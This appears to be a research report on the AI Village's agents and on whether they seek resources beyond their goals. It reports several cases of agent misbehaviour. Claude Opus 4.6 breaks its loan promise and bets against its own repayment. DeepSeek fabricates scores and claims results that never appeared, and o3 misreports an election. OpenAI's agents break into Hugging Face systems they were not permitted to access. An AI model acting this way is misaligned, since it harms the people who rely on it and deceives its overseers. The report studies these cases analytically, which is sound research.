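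The total is a poor guide to how much the results matter. One of the agents' published collections covers 69 conjectures from the Graffiti programs, which generate conjectures automatically, though Opus 5 also refuted some that mathematicians had proposed in refereed work. It kept a strict count, labelling duplicates and partial results "counts ZERO", and in late August it withdrew six disproofs at once. Other agents helped to catch its errors. In October, four of them ran one of its programs and found no problem, but two that read the code each found a defect. The figure of 15 retractions is less certain than the rest, since it seems to come from a farewell story to which 19 agents each added a sentence.

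Subscribers and players are harder to produce with a script. Opus 4.5's Substack audience rose by only about a tenth from its plateau after the agent gave out thousands of likes, according to AI Digest. AI Digest also reports that Opus 4.7 launched a daily number puzzle called Owlet on the first day of the goal, which had 32 players on the second day and then settled at around ten. The agent couldn't post on the technology forum Hacker News, which blocked its internet address, and staff turned down most of its requests to contact people, so it added features such as calendar reminders.

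### DeepSeek-V3.2's invented score

DeepSeek had a goal with no obvious unit, so it made up a points score for its relationships with outside agents. At one stage it reported their quality as "84.25 points (210.625% enhanced)". The percentage is exactly 84.25 divided by 40, so DeepSeek probably calculated it from the score and an arbitrary baseline rather than measuring anything else.

DeepSeek's score had reached 98.2 by mid-September, based partly on the GitHub campaign. Opus 4.8 discovered that the campaign's seven comments had never appeared. DeepSeek's command line had stopped working without showing an error, and DeepSeek had described the results it expected to see, including a reply from the person running one of the projects. It lowered its score to about 30, but this was no better founded, because DeepSeek had again chosen the number itself.

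It kept inventing measures after this. For about a week, it declined to congratulate almost any other agent to protect what it called its "Category A" percentage, and recorded more than 200 of these "strategic skips" as a success, according to AI Digest. It later admitted that the scheme worked against its goal. In October it spent nearly seven hours seeking a confirmation email from a help desk that never replied. It then declared the goal "fully achieved", using its own method, in which the process counted as proof.

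Other agents' numbers had similar problems. GPT-5.6 Sol examined 38 forecasts that Kimi K3 had marked as correct and found that 13 had already come true when Kimi recorded them. It also found that the "7,599,000 tips" in Grok 4.5's project was a label rather than a count.

Little of this growth gave the agents more to work with. A page brings its author an audience only if somebody reads it, and publishing at this rate used up build time that the whole Village shared. Sonnet 4.6 refused every offer from other agents to exchange links. An agent trying to build an audience would probably have accepted, because links bring visitors and help a site rank in searches. Opus 4.5's subscribers were a resource, but its goal explicitly included gaining them.

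### Ṁ500 and a loan

Mana was different because it was both a number to maximise and something an agent could spend. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had the goal of maximising their mana on Manifold, where users bet on whether future events will happen. More mana allows larger bets, but it is of little use outside Manifold. A share in the correct outcome pays Ṁ1, and a share in the wrong one pays nothing. Traders can sell before the result is known, but the price may have fallen, and a large sale pushes it down further.

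Opus 4.6 started with Ṁ500 and accepted a loan of Ṁ5,000 from a Manifold user, with Opus 4.5 relaying messages between them (AI Digest does not give the date). The loan made its stake 11 times as large, which is the kind of step one would expect from Omohundro's argument. Opus 4.6's goal was to maximise mana, and the loan raised the balance on its screen but not its net worth, since it owed as much as it had received.

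The agent bet heavily on the tennis player Jannik Sinner. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists a first-person essay about the loan whose title includes "Bet It All on Tennis". According to floomf2653, a reader who reconstructed the episode from the Village's recordings, Opus placed the bets after hallucinating that Sinner had won two Grand Slam titles. If it thought the tournaments were already decided, shares that paid out on those wins must have seemed underpriced.

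On Wednesday 5 August, two days before the loan was due, Opus promised the money back. "I absolutely intend to repay", it wrote.

### Thursday 6 August: the theft and the warnings

Shortly before noon Pacific time, Opus 4.6 discovered its mistake about Sinner. In its recorded reasoning, it called its position "genuinely precarious", because the loan was due the next day and nearly all its mana was in bets it couldn't easily sell. It considered selling the Sinner shares at a loss. At this point it clearly meant to pay, since an agent planning to default would have no reason to worry about the deadline.

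At about 1:55 p.m., Opus 4.5 wrote to three Manifold users on Opus 4.6's behalf, saying that it was selling its tennis bets and asking them to send money. Immediately afterwards, somebody broke into Opus 4.6's account and transferred Ṁ1,765, most of what it had available. The agent had left its access token, a key that lets software use the account, in a file anyone could read. The mana was back within 11 minutes. People later concluded that the intruder was a "white hat", someone who breaks in to expose a weakness rather than to profit. Opus 4.5, meanwhile, told the three users not to send anything.

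Half an hour later, one of them asked Opus 4.5 to have Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the lender. The account had just proved insecure and Opus 4.6 had been betting on imaginary tennis results, so the lender had good reason to want to secure whatever was left. But to Opus 4.6, this was a second-hand instruction to empty its account, received within an hour of a theft. It refused to act on a relayed message and said the user should email it directly. It did send Ṁ100 that afternoon as a sign of good faith.

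GLM-5.2, whose goal was to maximise AI wellbeing, began routinely monitoring Opus 4.6's public Manifold page after the theft. It also kept a numbered list of behaviour it considered harmful to agents, in which Pattern 14 was manipulation by outsiders. At 3:12 p.m. the same user repeated the request to Opus 4.6 through Manifold's own messages. Four minutes later GLM announced "Pattern 14 Instance #58" and suggested that Opus say clearly that it was not sending the mana.

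At 3:24 p.m. GLM told the chat room that Opus faced a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". The three parties were the user who had passed on the request; the lender, who had called the affair a scam; and another Manifold user who had joined in. GLM asked the other agents to be careful about relaying any more demands. Nothing in floomf2653's account shows that the three had coordinated, and people who see a borrower in trouble might ask for the same thing independently.

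At 3:57 p.m. Opus 4.6 edited its memory, changing the line "IGNORE ALL SPAM" to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". From then on, the new instruction was already in its prompt whenever a message about the loan arrived. Opus no longer had to judge whether such a message was spam, because the instruction covered the lender's reasonable requests as well as any real scam.

### Friday 7 August: the refusal

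The next morning, Opus 4.5 opened its Substack messages and found that one of the three users had offered to supply the mana Opus 4.6 needed. In the message above the offer, Opus 4.5 had asked for all the mana to go to the lender. It didn't remember writing this message, which contradicted what the agents now believed about the loan, so it concluded that somebody had impersonated it.

The reconstruction by floomf2653 gives a more mundane explanation. Opus 4.5 had relayed the request to this user the day before, but then sent Opus 4.6's refusal only to the other two users. The conversation Opus 4.5 reopened therefore contained the request but not the refusal. GLM accepted the claim of impersonation and catalogued it as instance 66 of Pattern 14, eight entries after the one from the previous afternoon.

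At 12:07 p.m. Opus 4.6 gave its final answer. It would not forward any mana to the lender, even if somebody else supplied the full amount, because paying Ṁ5,150, presumably the debt with interest, "would gut my balance and directly contradict my goal". Users then proposed schemes that would have earned it a good deal of mana if it repaid, but it also turned those down.

Manifold also had a market on whether Opus would repay the loan. Opus bet on NO, and later said it did so for profit. The bet paid out only if Opus kept the money, which gave it another reason to default, and any mana it won would come from people who had bet that it would keep its word. AI Digest doesn't say when Opus placed the bet or how large it was. If Opus bet before refusing to repay, it had already decided not to pay while others were still trading on its promise.

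Opus 4.5, whose goal was to gain subscribers, presented the refusal on Substack as an AI holding firm under public pressure, which made a better story than a borrower defaulting. As floomf2653 points out, three agents with different goals contributed to the outcome: one was maximising money, one protected the first from distress and one publicised the result. Earlier cases of persuasion between Village agents mostly wasted the agents' own time, but this one cost a person Ṁ5,000 in play money.

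### Donations or requests to repay

After the theft, users sent Opus 4.6 more than Ṁ5,000. In a draft post, three of the agents wrote that the community had spontaneously restored the account, with one user giving Ṁ5,000 and dozens of others giving Ṁ10 each. They said the balance rose above Ṁ5,800 and was higher on Friday morning than before the theft. AI Digest's model-written summary of the four months repeats this version, describing a rescue by "spontaneous community donations".

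The reader's reconstruction contradicts it. Manifold charges Ṁ10 to message another user and gives the money to the recipient. In this version, the dozens of small gifts were fees for messages telling Opus to repay its loan. The user who sent Ṁ5,000 also attached a message asking Opus to use it for the debt. This version is more convincing because it explains why so many people gave exactly the same small sum. It also links to the recordings, although floomf2653 warns that the times are approximate and once dates events of 6 August to the 5th.

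The agents read the payments differently at the time. That Thursday they classed the messages as part of the pressure campaign, but in the draft post they described the same messages as acts of kindness. The payments gave Opus no reason to settle its debt in either version.

The difference matters a good deal in judging Opus. In the agents' version, it kept gifts from well-wishers, while in the reader's, it declined to do what somebody had sent it Ṁ5,000 to do and kept the money. Opus could apparently have afforded to pay, since a payment of Ṁ5,150 from the Ṁ5,800 in its account would have left about Ṁ650. That was more than the Ṁ500 it had started with, and it would still have had three months to trade.

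Opus did little with the balance it had defaulted to protect. It set up a bot to place one small bet every day, which earned Manifold's bonus for an unbroken streak, but it kept no proper record of its trades. By the end of the goal it had Ṁ44.25 in cash and about 45 unsettled bets. Its starting mana, the loan and the large gift add up to Ṁ10,500, of which it is known to have returned Ṁ100. This was a poor result, though the open bets may have been worth something, so the rest was not necessarily lost.

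### GPT-5.6 Sol, the other mana trader

GPT-5.6 Sol joined the Village on 9 July and received the mana goal within hours. Somebody on Manifold offered it a loan too, and it declined. According to AI Digest, it began with a public ledger. Sol wrote down central, cautious and pessimistic estimates of the probability before looking at what a trade would cost, and it capped how much it would stake on related events. It preferred questions that an official data release or a weather station would settle, and it compared Manifold's prices with those on the real-money exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi.

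It also recorded streak bonuses as "funding, not profit", which kept it from confusing the two. Opus 4.6 could have confused them when it borrowed, because the loan raised its balance by Ṁ5,000 without its earning anything.

For a time Sol was too careful to do its job. By August it was waiting 11 minutes between steps and repeatedly posting that it had found no eligible trade. A staff member and Nervli, another agent's human collaborator, objected. Sol conceded that its controls had produced "goal-defeating paralysis" and made 16 trades the same afternoon. Opus had as much reason to listen on 7 August, when people were offering it profitable ways to pay, but by then it had labelled such advice as pressure in its notes.

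Sol also made factual mistakes. It once compared the wrong deadline in a bet about the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and it sold its position on a Nintendo question after realising it had misread the rules. After the US elections in November, it reported an overnight gain of Ṁ87.76, then went through all 558 of its bets and found 20 losses, worth about Ṁ186, that Manifold's list of payouts had omitted. It corrected the result to a loss of Ṁ98. When the goal ended, it put its realised trading profit at Ṁ1,515.47 and insisted that people not confuse this figure with its cash, open bets or gifts.

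That profit can't be compared directly with Opus 4.6's Ṁ44.25, which is a cash balance. Still, Sol shows that a goal of maximising mana does not by itself lead an agent to borrow and default. Sol may have refused the loan out of a general reluctance to get involved rather than restraint, since it turned down almost everything that people and agents offered it that summer. It also had no debt to repay, so it never faced the choice that Opus faced on 7 August.

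### Did Opus 4.6 serve its goal or guard its balance?

Opus may have taken its instructions literally. The goal was to maximise mana, every payment to the lender would reduce it, and the reported wording made no exception for debts. Opus gave this as its reason. Its bet against its own repayment fits this explanation, since it was another way to gain mana from the default. The model had behaved similarly elsewhere. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6, running a simulated business for Andon Labs, offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". It later refused many more refunds, and celebrated this when it looked back on the year.

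But the goal alone can't explain why Opus changed its mind, because it had the same goal on the Wednesday, when it promised to repay, and on the Thursday morning, when it was considering selling at a loss to do so. Refusing also wasn't an especially good way to maximise mana over the remaining three months, since a borrower that repays can borrow again, and users had also offered profitable deals. Refusing served the goal only in the narrow sense that it avoided an immediate fall in Opus's balance.

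Alternatively, Opus may have come to value its holdings in themselves. Its complaint that payment would "gut" its balance sounds possessive, as does its refusal to pass on money that somebody else was willing to provide for the payment. Forwarding that money would have left Opus no worse off than before. But an agent that only cared about its assigned total would also have refused, because keeping the money would raise the total by more than Ṁ5,000. The refusal alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

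Opus's behaviour over the following months is evidence that it wasn't attached to the mana. It risked nearly all of it on bets, with too few records to tell whether they were working. An agent that prized its holdings would presumably have taken more care of them. Opus also seems to have forgotten the loan, since on the day set aside for reflection in November it had to look up the episode in the Village's history. It then described its broken promise and its bet against repayment without making excuses.

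floomf2653 attributes Opus's change of mind on the Thursday to the theft, GLM's warnings and the edited line of memory, after which Opus saw repayment as giving in to coercion rather than keeping a promise. The order of events supports this, and the edited memory could have carried a brief alarm into the next day. But GLM's part is easy to overstate. Opus had refused to send all its mana at about 2:24 p.m., nearly an hour before GLM's first warning about the repayment requests, and when it gave its reasons on the Friday it mentioned its balance and its goal, not a campaign. Nobody has rerun the day without GLM, but the theft alone may have made Opus suspicious, in which case GLM mainly helped turn a sensible refusal to trust one message into a refusal to repay at all.

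The end of the goal might have been a better test. From 6 November, Opus had no assigned reason to keep its mana, so if it had defaulted only to serve its goal, it could have repaid the lender. Neither AI Digest nor floomf2653 reports that it did. But by then its cash would have covered less than 1% of the debt, and it would have had to sell its open bets to pay more.

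## What agents gathered when free to choose their goals

Every few weeks, staff let the Village's agents choose their own goals. These free periods are the most direct evidence on whether agents want resources for their own sake. An agent that collects followers under an assigned goal may just be following instructions. In a free week, no instructions call for followers, money or access, but the agent keeps its notes, accounts and internet connection, and often has months of history to draw on. Binksmith explains that staff keep agents in the Village because they want to see what culture emerges across very different goals.

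*Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025), a workshop paper, proposes a purer version of this arrangement, in which agents get no outside rewards and act only from curiosity. In the Village, by contrast, staff often suggest activities, rule others out or urge the agents to keep busy. Kozobarich describes the project as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment.

### What agents did in each free period

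The table covers 12 free periods and is based on AI Digest's timeline and its model-written summaries. It sorts activities by their apparent purpose. "Making" means producing something for others to read, look at or use, and "documenting" means keeping records, including records of the Village itself. The last column lists activities that would mainly help an agent gain a larger audience, more contacts, money, access or influence. It also includes doubtful cases, so the table is more likely to overstate the agents' interest in resources than to understate it.

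| Period | Making | Documenting | Playing | Helping | Reach or resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 May 2025 | – | Report on the charity drive | – | – | One-Million-Reach plan |
| 12–15 May 2025 | Science fiction story | – | – | – | Plan for a 100-person event |
| 19–25 June 2025 | – | – | – | – | Rotating leadership; Gemini's browser repairs |
| 16–17 July 2025 | – | – | Role-playing game | – | Merchandise stores |
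| 13–15 August 2025 | Dashboards | Browser settings | – | – | Twitter account; volunteers for a data project |
| 25–29 August 2025 | Newsletter articles | Bug reports | 2048, sudoku | – | – |
| 6–10 October 2025 | Computer art, NASA picture bot | Archive of research papers | – | Chart templates | Posts on Twitter; access to news services |
| 8–12 December 2025 | Activity dashboard, essays | "Atlas of Friction" | – | Sending a file to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Contact databases |
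| 16–20 February 2026 | Essays, toolkits | Event log, handbook | – | Farewell to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Call for other AI villages |
| 30 March to late April 2026 | – | Reflections | Role-playing game | – | Contact hubs for outside agents |
| Late May 2026 | "Fragments" of prose | – | – | – | DeepSeek's rollout of its method |
| From 1 December 2026 | Essays, browser toys | – | – | Comments on others' art | – |

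Ten of the 12 rows have an entry in the last column, so agents regularly looked for reach, access or influence in their free time. But few of these efforts took up much of the period, and staff had suggested several of them. Only the stores involved money, and none of the efforts was an attempt to get more computing power.

In the week of 25 August 2025, according to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote eight newsletter articles and Claude Opus 4.1 declared 13 sudoku puzzles in a row to be broken. Claude Opus 4 played 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles. It reportedly made its first 512 tile days before its first 128, which can't be right, so small details in these summaries deserve little weight.

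In October, staff asked the agents to choose anything except documents, spreadsheets and bug reports, because the agents had already produced so many of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer art, and o3 tried to build a bot that would fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) also describes Gemini 2.5 Pro spending days trying to get credentials for news services and Google's developer tools so that it could automate a news digest. When getting them proved too difficult, it produced the digest by hand.

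The agents were keenest on record-keeping in February 2026, when they compiled a log of the Village's history that grew from 276 to 487 events in a day or two. About a dozen agents reserved blocks of entry numbers to avoid overwriting each other. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that the newly arrived Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote 52 essays on how groups of agents fail. Another AI Digest summary, *DeepSeek News Wire*, reports that the Village spent two days "building its own museum". DeepSeek-V3.2 had shown similar tastes a month earlier, when it was elected to set everyone's goal and chose a game and then a knowledge base.

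For most of April 2026, only the agents in the second chat room were free to choose their goals, while others ran the charity drive. The free agents mostly played a role-playing game that the Village had built in March, where they accumulated levels and damage points that had no value outside the game. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became the room's first level 20 Rogue, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 6.8 million points of damage.

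### The One-Million-Reach plan and other bids for an audience

The agents' most ambitious attempt to reach a large audience came on 10 May 2025, the day after the first charity drive ended. Staff had left the agents unsupervised to review the drive and consider their next goal. The agents began planning a "One-Million-Reach" project, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested branding for it. No goal required an audience of that size, and AI Digest doesn't mention what the agents planned to do with it. This resembles Kokotajlo's story, in which agents build a following first and find uses for it later.

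The plan was short-lived. In the holiday that began two days later, the agents wrote a 160-sentence science fiction story, then started planning an event to celebrate a new story with 100 people. Staff adopted the event as the next goal and, according to AI Digest, offered to change the wording if the agents wanted edits. Agents with a lasting desire for a mass audience would be unlikely to drop a plan to reach a million people for an event with 100. They had also just spent five weeks on publicity when staff asked them to think ahead, so another publicity project was an obvious proposal.

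Similarly, the agents kept repairing the merchandise stores during the July holiday, after the contest had ended, but AI Digest's account of the August holiday describes only new projects.

Staff opened the August holiday by suggesting that the agents explore Twitter. Claude Opus 4 said that an internal restriction prevented it from creating an account, and Gemini gave up for the same reason. Only o3 completed the email verification and anti-bot checks and opened a new account. The others agreed to supply material for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's existing account, which had 476 followers, according to AI Digest. Their agreement suggests that they had little interest in gaining followers of their own.

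Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter is harder to explain away. AI Digest reports that the agent's first act on joining the Village in November 2025 was to start a Substack, while the other agents were struggling with a broken GitHub workflow. In the free week of February 2026, Mark Carrigan, a researcher at the University of Manchester, suggested that it write a call for other people to set up AI villages, which he published on his blog. In the post, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) invited anyone running such an experiment to write to the agents through their Substack. The agent had sought an audience without apparent instruction, kept it through unrelated goals and used it to look for contacts.

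After four months under orders to maximise its subscribers, Opus 4.5 used its free time in December 2026 to build Quiet Words, a website of short essays that each respond to another agent's work. AI Digest reports no further campaign for subscribers. Opus 4.5 may value writing and getting replies more than having a large readership. That fits how it spent much of its free week in December 2025, exchanging philosophical letters with people and other copies of Claude.

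Two other agents, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, spent that week in December 2025 building contact databases like those sales teams use. According to AI Digest, they were trying to empty their inboxes, which staff had suggested as a side task. The origin of the contact hubs of spring 2026 is less clear. One advertised live exchanges with more than 12 outside agents, but AI Digest's list of projects does not date it, so it may have come from an assigned goal.

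### An archive of 44,363 chambers

Claude Opus 4.6's Liminal Archive is the largest single thing the Village's agents reportedly made for pleasure. It is a website of 44,363 "chambers", each a short piece of text with animations, which visitors explore one at a time. AI Digest attributes the site to the agent's "maximize your joy" streak.

But the archive began under an assigned goal. On 27 April 2026, staff asked each agent to build an interactive world and to "keep adding and expanding more and more for the entire week". AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) reports that Opus had 4,000 chambers by the end of that week and calls them "hand-crafted". The Village ran for 20 hours that week, which works out to one chamber every 18 seconds, so a script probably produced many of them. Opus added the other 40,000 or so later, but AI Digest doesn't date the joy streak, so it is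 unclear how many it added when it was free to do something else.

The archive fits one part of the definition of excess accumulation, because Opus produced far more than any visitor could explore and apparently continued after the assigned week. But the chambers hardly count as a resource. Opus can't spend them, they give it no access to anything, and AI Digest reports no readers it could ask for help. They aren't a reliable memory either, since Opus tends to forget its projects and rediscover them later. The archive could become useful if people or later agents started to rely on it, but there is little sign of that.

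The same agent did badly when its goal was to maximise mana, which it could at least spend. Each chamber takes Opus only a little computing time, but apart from Manifold's daily betting bonuses, gains in mana depend mostly on correct forecasts or other people's generosity. An agent can therefore be very good at increasing a number and still be poor at acquiring power.

### Projects that outlast their goals

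Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest example of an agent that kept its habits after the goal that encouraged them had ended. It had made 122,729 web pages on animal wellbeing under an earlier goal. When it was free to choose its own, it started *Field Notes from an Archivist Moth*, a collection of very short notes. By the end of 4 December 2026 it reported 1,075,000 of them, according to AI Digest. Its session titles show the count rising from about 880,000 during the last hour of that day, an increase of more than 3,000 notes a minute.

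This habit looks intrinsic in the sense that it continues when no goal requires it. But what Sonnet keeps producing is numbered items, and it had refused the links that might have brought its earlier pages an audience. The habit also predates the animal goal, since Sonnet wrote 24 essays on its first day.

Other agents keep to one kind of work whatever staff ask for. AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* reports that the agent spent 130 days writing things down and verifying them. Kimi K3 was assigned to forecast AI progress but increasingly catalogued local bans on new data centres. AI Digest's *Kimi K3* reports that the agent's list grew from 9 jurisdictions to 111 in one morning, and its notes give a total of 534 on 5 November. Kimi K3 told staff that its work had drifted towards "operational logging", which protected the accuracy of its forecasts but did not add to them.

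Claude Fable 5 went further, neglecting money even though it had explicit instructions to make it. From July to November 2026, its goal was to maximise the profit from a merchandise store, but it spent much of its time on projects that brought in little or no money. According to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*, it wrote about 80 fables, trained a tiny language model on the Village's chat logs and drew hundreds of illustrations for another agent's poetry. Some of this work may have attracted customers, but Fable concluded in August that it had been optimising for "craft and goodwill, not conversion". The store had made roughly $360 from about 20 orders when the profile was written in early November.

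### The joy period of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, staff gave the agents until 11 December to maximise their own joy. The agents spent the first four days quite differently. GPT-5.6 Sol made Pocket Sunroom, a small browser toy, and wrote in its notes that it should prefer "small finite works" and rest, and avoid quotas. AI Digest reports that it also commented on the other agents' art. Claude Opus 4.7 spent much of 4 December on standby in seven-minute pauses, according to the session titles in AI Digest's profile. Claude Opus 4.5 had finished 219 essays for Quiet Words by that afternoon.

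These choices only partly match what the agents had predicted. Each agent in the Village fills in an onboarding worksheet alone, which includes a question about what it would do on a free day. Sol had written that it would make a tiny simulation, and did something close to that. Opus 4.7 had expected to read a long novel and build a generator of imaginary constellations. Sonnet 4.6 had pictured following an obscure topic and having a long conversation with another agent, but hadn't mentioned writing a million notes.

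The worksheet also asked some agents what features or resources they would like the Village to add, so they could easily have asked for money or computing power. The profiles of five Claude models include their answers, and all five asked for some kind of shared workspace. Several wanted better memory, Opus 4.7 wanted to see what was on its colleagues' screens, and Claude Fable 5.1 also asked for a bigger monitor. These are modest resources, and none of the five asked for money, more computing power or authority over others.

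A few agents did say they wanted standing. According to AI Digest, Kimi K3 wrote that it wanted, "irrationally, to be remembered", and Claude Opus 5 wrote that it wanted someone to trust it with something hard, although it suspected this was partly a pose. These statements are weak evidence either way, because the same worksheets were poor predictors of what agents would do.

### Wording, copying and leftover goals

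Staff's wording may account for some of this behaviour. "Holiday" and "joy" suggest leisure, and a model trained on many human descriptions of holidays will probably not respond by trying to build a large business. In the February 2026 message, by contrast, staff urged the agents not to "sleep, wait, or monitor", which led to a burst of essays and archives. Opus 4.5 wrote thousands of fragments a day around the start of June 2026 but only seven essays on 4 December, so the emphasis on joy may have slowed it down, though it evidently did not slow Sonnet 4.6.

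Claude Fable 5.1, one of the Village's own agents, analysed 17 months of Village logs for a paper on the gap between what agents report and what they do. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* reports the agent's finding that 1,574 automated nudges in the chat had no lasting effect, whereas one edit to the standing prompt raised agents' use of a certain kind of comment from 0% to 78% in three days. The prompt also repeats the current goal at every turn, so a word like "joy" in the goal could influence agents more than a passing remark from staff.

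Agents may also copy each other. At the start of the February free week, about nine of them started working on the same small piece of website code. In the week when agents were assigned to build worlds, several competed to have the largest, although staff had asked them not to let others sway them. The number of "secrets" in Opus 4.5's world rose from 165 to 600,000 in two days. On 4 December 2026, Opus 4.5 was celebrating Sonnet 4.6's millionth field note. If agents copy each other, a dozen of them choosing to work on one archive is closer to one choice than to 12 independent choices.

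It is hard to tell copying from a shared disposition, because the agents have the same prompt and many come from the same company. Fable 5.1 at first found evidence of imitation in its logs. It withdrew the finding when the effect disappeared after it controlled for stable differences between the groups or periods being compared (a statistical technique called fixed effects).

Agents kept pursuing earlier goals when they were free to choose new ones. In August 2025, o3 spent a free week looking for a spreadsheet it had also spent the previous week's games contest trying to find. Staff told it that the spreadsheet had never existed. In October, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still making charts of personality tests from a week in September with an assigned goal. In December 2025, staff tried to prevent this by asking agents to pick an entirely new goal and record the change in their memory.

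Many assigned goals involved donors, customers, subscribers or players, so leftover goals should, if anything, make agents look more interested in resources than they are. That agents rarely sought reach in December 2026 is more informative because several had been required to maximise such things during the previous four months.

The rules on contacting people are a more serious problem for the later periods, because after December 2025 agents could no longer write freely to strangers. Their lack of interest in new contacts may partly be obedience to the rules. In February 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to email 34 volunteers from a park cleanup, but found that it had no list of their addresses and that its account couldn't send mail outside the Village. In the free weeks of August and October 2025, before these restrictions, the agents could have written to almost anyone, but they spent most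 of their time on puzzles, bug reports, computer art and a bot for pictures of space.

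## Explaining the pattern and testing for excess

Village agents may have gathered so little in their free time because of the rules on contacting people. They may also have wanted resources only when a goal needed them, lacked the skill to get more, had nothing to gain from success, or held back because of the character their companies had trained into them. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each leads to a different prediction.

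| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources were only a means to the goal | Agents stop gathering when the goal no longer needs it | Charity appeals stopped when the drives ended | o3 tried to stay leader after a vote against it |
| Agents lacked skill or forgot | Many attempts fail, and better models gather more | Suspended accounts and lost logins | Agents seldom tried in free periods |
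| Staff rules closed the routes | Agents gather more before the rules, and ask for more than staff allow | Staff refused two requests from DeepSeek-V3.2 in October 2026 | Agents spent most of their free weeks in August and October 2025 on puzzles, bug reports and art |
| Nothing rewarded success | Agents take more when they expect a grade | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 kept a loan although no grade depended on it |
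| Trained character restrained them | A model behaves alike in different settings | Claude models wouldn't tick "I am not a robot" | GPT-5.6 Sol was cautious in the Village but took part in the July intrusion |

### Means, skill, rules and character

The best evidence that usefulness drives gathering comes from outside the Village. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models short computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team. When policy allowed the shortcut, agents took it in 17 of 210 runs where it helped with the task, and only once where it didn't.

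Whether agents needed the shortcut mattered even more. Agents broke the rule in 4 of 210 runs when the shortcut was forbidden and the official procedure worked. The number rose to 37 when the researchers blocked the official procedure. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. These agents mostly took things when they had a use for them, and even then they usually left the task unfinished rather than break the rule.

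The behaviour of o3 is harder to explain this way. While the agents were planning their 2025 event, viewers urged them to hold an election because o3 had simply taken the lead. Tekofsky reports that one agent voted for o3, one voted against, and a third missed the vote, so o3 concluded that it should stay on by default. Viewers then voted, and o3 announced that it had won without checking the count. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3, and o3 stepped down.

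The event needed an organiser, but it didn't have to be o3. Tekofsky describes this as something close to a beginner's attempt at power-seeking, and notes that o3 kept putting itself in charge of other projects too. But o3 also made up all kinds of data when it couldn't find real data, so the false result may have been another placeholder. It would be more worrying if o3 had invented only the facts that kept it in charge.

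A lack of skill explains failed attempts better than it explains an absence of attempts. An agent that wanted followers but was bad at using websites should have had many failed sign-ups in its free weeks, and most agents had few. But failure can discourage later attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro filled its memory with interface errors during the merchandise contest, and Tekofsky suggests that these notes led it to treat its next misclick as another bug. The charity totals don't show how much skill mattered, because the drive with the more capable models also had a smaller audience.

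Staff rules can explain why agents made few new human contacts after December 2025, but not why they made so few in earlier free weeks. The obstacle to accumulating money, by contrast, existed from the start. A member of the Village's team wrote in 2025 that "make as much money as possible" had been a leading candidate for the first goal. The team chose a charity drive instead because the agents had no bank accounts and would probably have leaked account details on the live stream. An agent in these conditions may never ask for cash simply because it has noticed that it has nowhere to keep it.

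Trained character probably explains some of the differences between models. In *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each. Yet Opus 4.6 also kept a lender's Ṁ5,000 in the Village. It defaulted after a theft, a day of warnings and a change to its own notes, whereas the tasks in *Instrumental Choices* were short and began with no history. A model may lose its usual restraint after a bad entry in its memory.

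### Reward and the Hugging Face incident

Village staff have themselves proposed the reward explanation, in a comparison with a much more serious case. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that autonomous AI agents had broken into some of the company's systems, which host AI models and datasets. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI said they were its own.

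OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking security tests with reduced safeguards and got into OpenAI and Hugging Face systems that their tasks did not permit them to access. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also reports that models under test caused the incident. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of it.

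The company traces the behaviour partly to training. During one training run, agents increasingly probed systems they were supposed to leave alone, and training then reinforced this. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might help the group. This behavior is much closer to what Omohundro predicted than anything staff have reported from the Village. The collecting also went beyond what the tasks required. Many agents had found the correct answer days earlier but carried on because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this. Their collecting was therefore excessive but still apparently instrumental,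 since they thought they needed it to pass.

Village agents also get goals they can't achieve, such as reducing global poverty, but staff have not seen them turn to desperate measures. Staff suggest this is because nobody rewards or selects the agents for succeeding, and the agents probably know it. As evidence, staff cite Gemini 2.5 Pro, which struggles with almost any task. It fell into despair and, in their view, misbehaved as a result. But Gemini had no reward at stake either, so although its case supports a link between despair and misbehaviour, it counts slightly against the idea that an agent needs a reward at stake to despair.

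The settings also differed in other ways:

| | AI Village | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 27, each running a different model | About 1,200, running two models |
| Internet access | Staff provide it | OpenAI withheld it |
| Communication | Shared group chat | Mostly no permitted channel |
| Security safeguards | Always on | Sometimes off |
| Help | Help desk address in every prompt | No instructions for reaching researchers |
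| Measure of success | Usually no pass mark | Automatic grader |
| Length of work | Months, with changing goals | Separate test tasks |

Any of these differences could matter. Village agents already have the internet and a way to talk to each other, so they don't have to break a rule to get either. An agent with a help desk can report that it is stuck. After the incident, OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. That change didn't alter the model's past rewards, so reward can't be the whole explanation.

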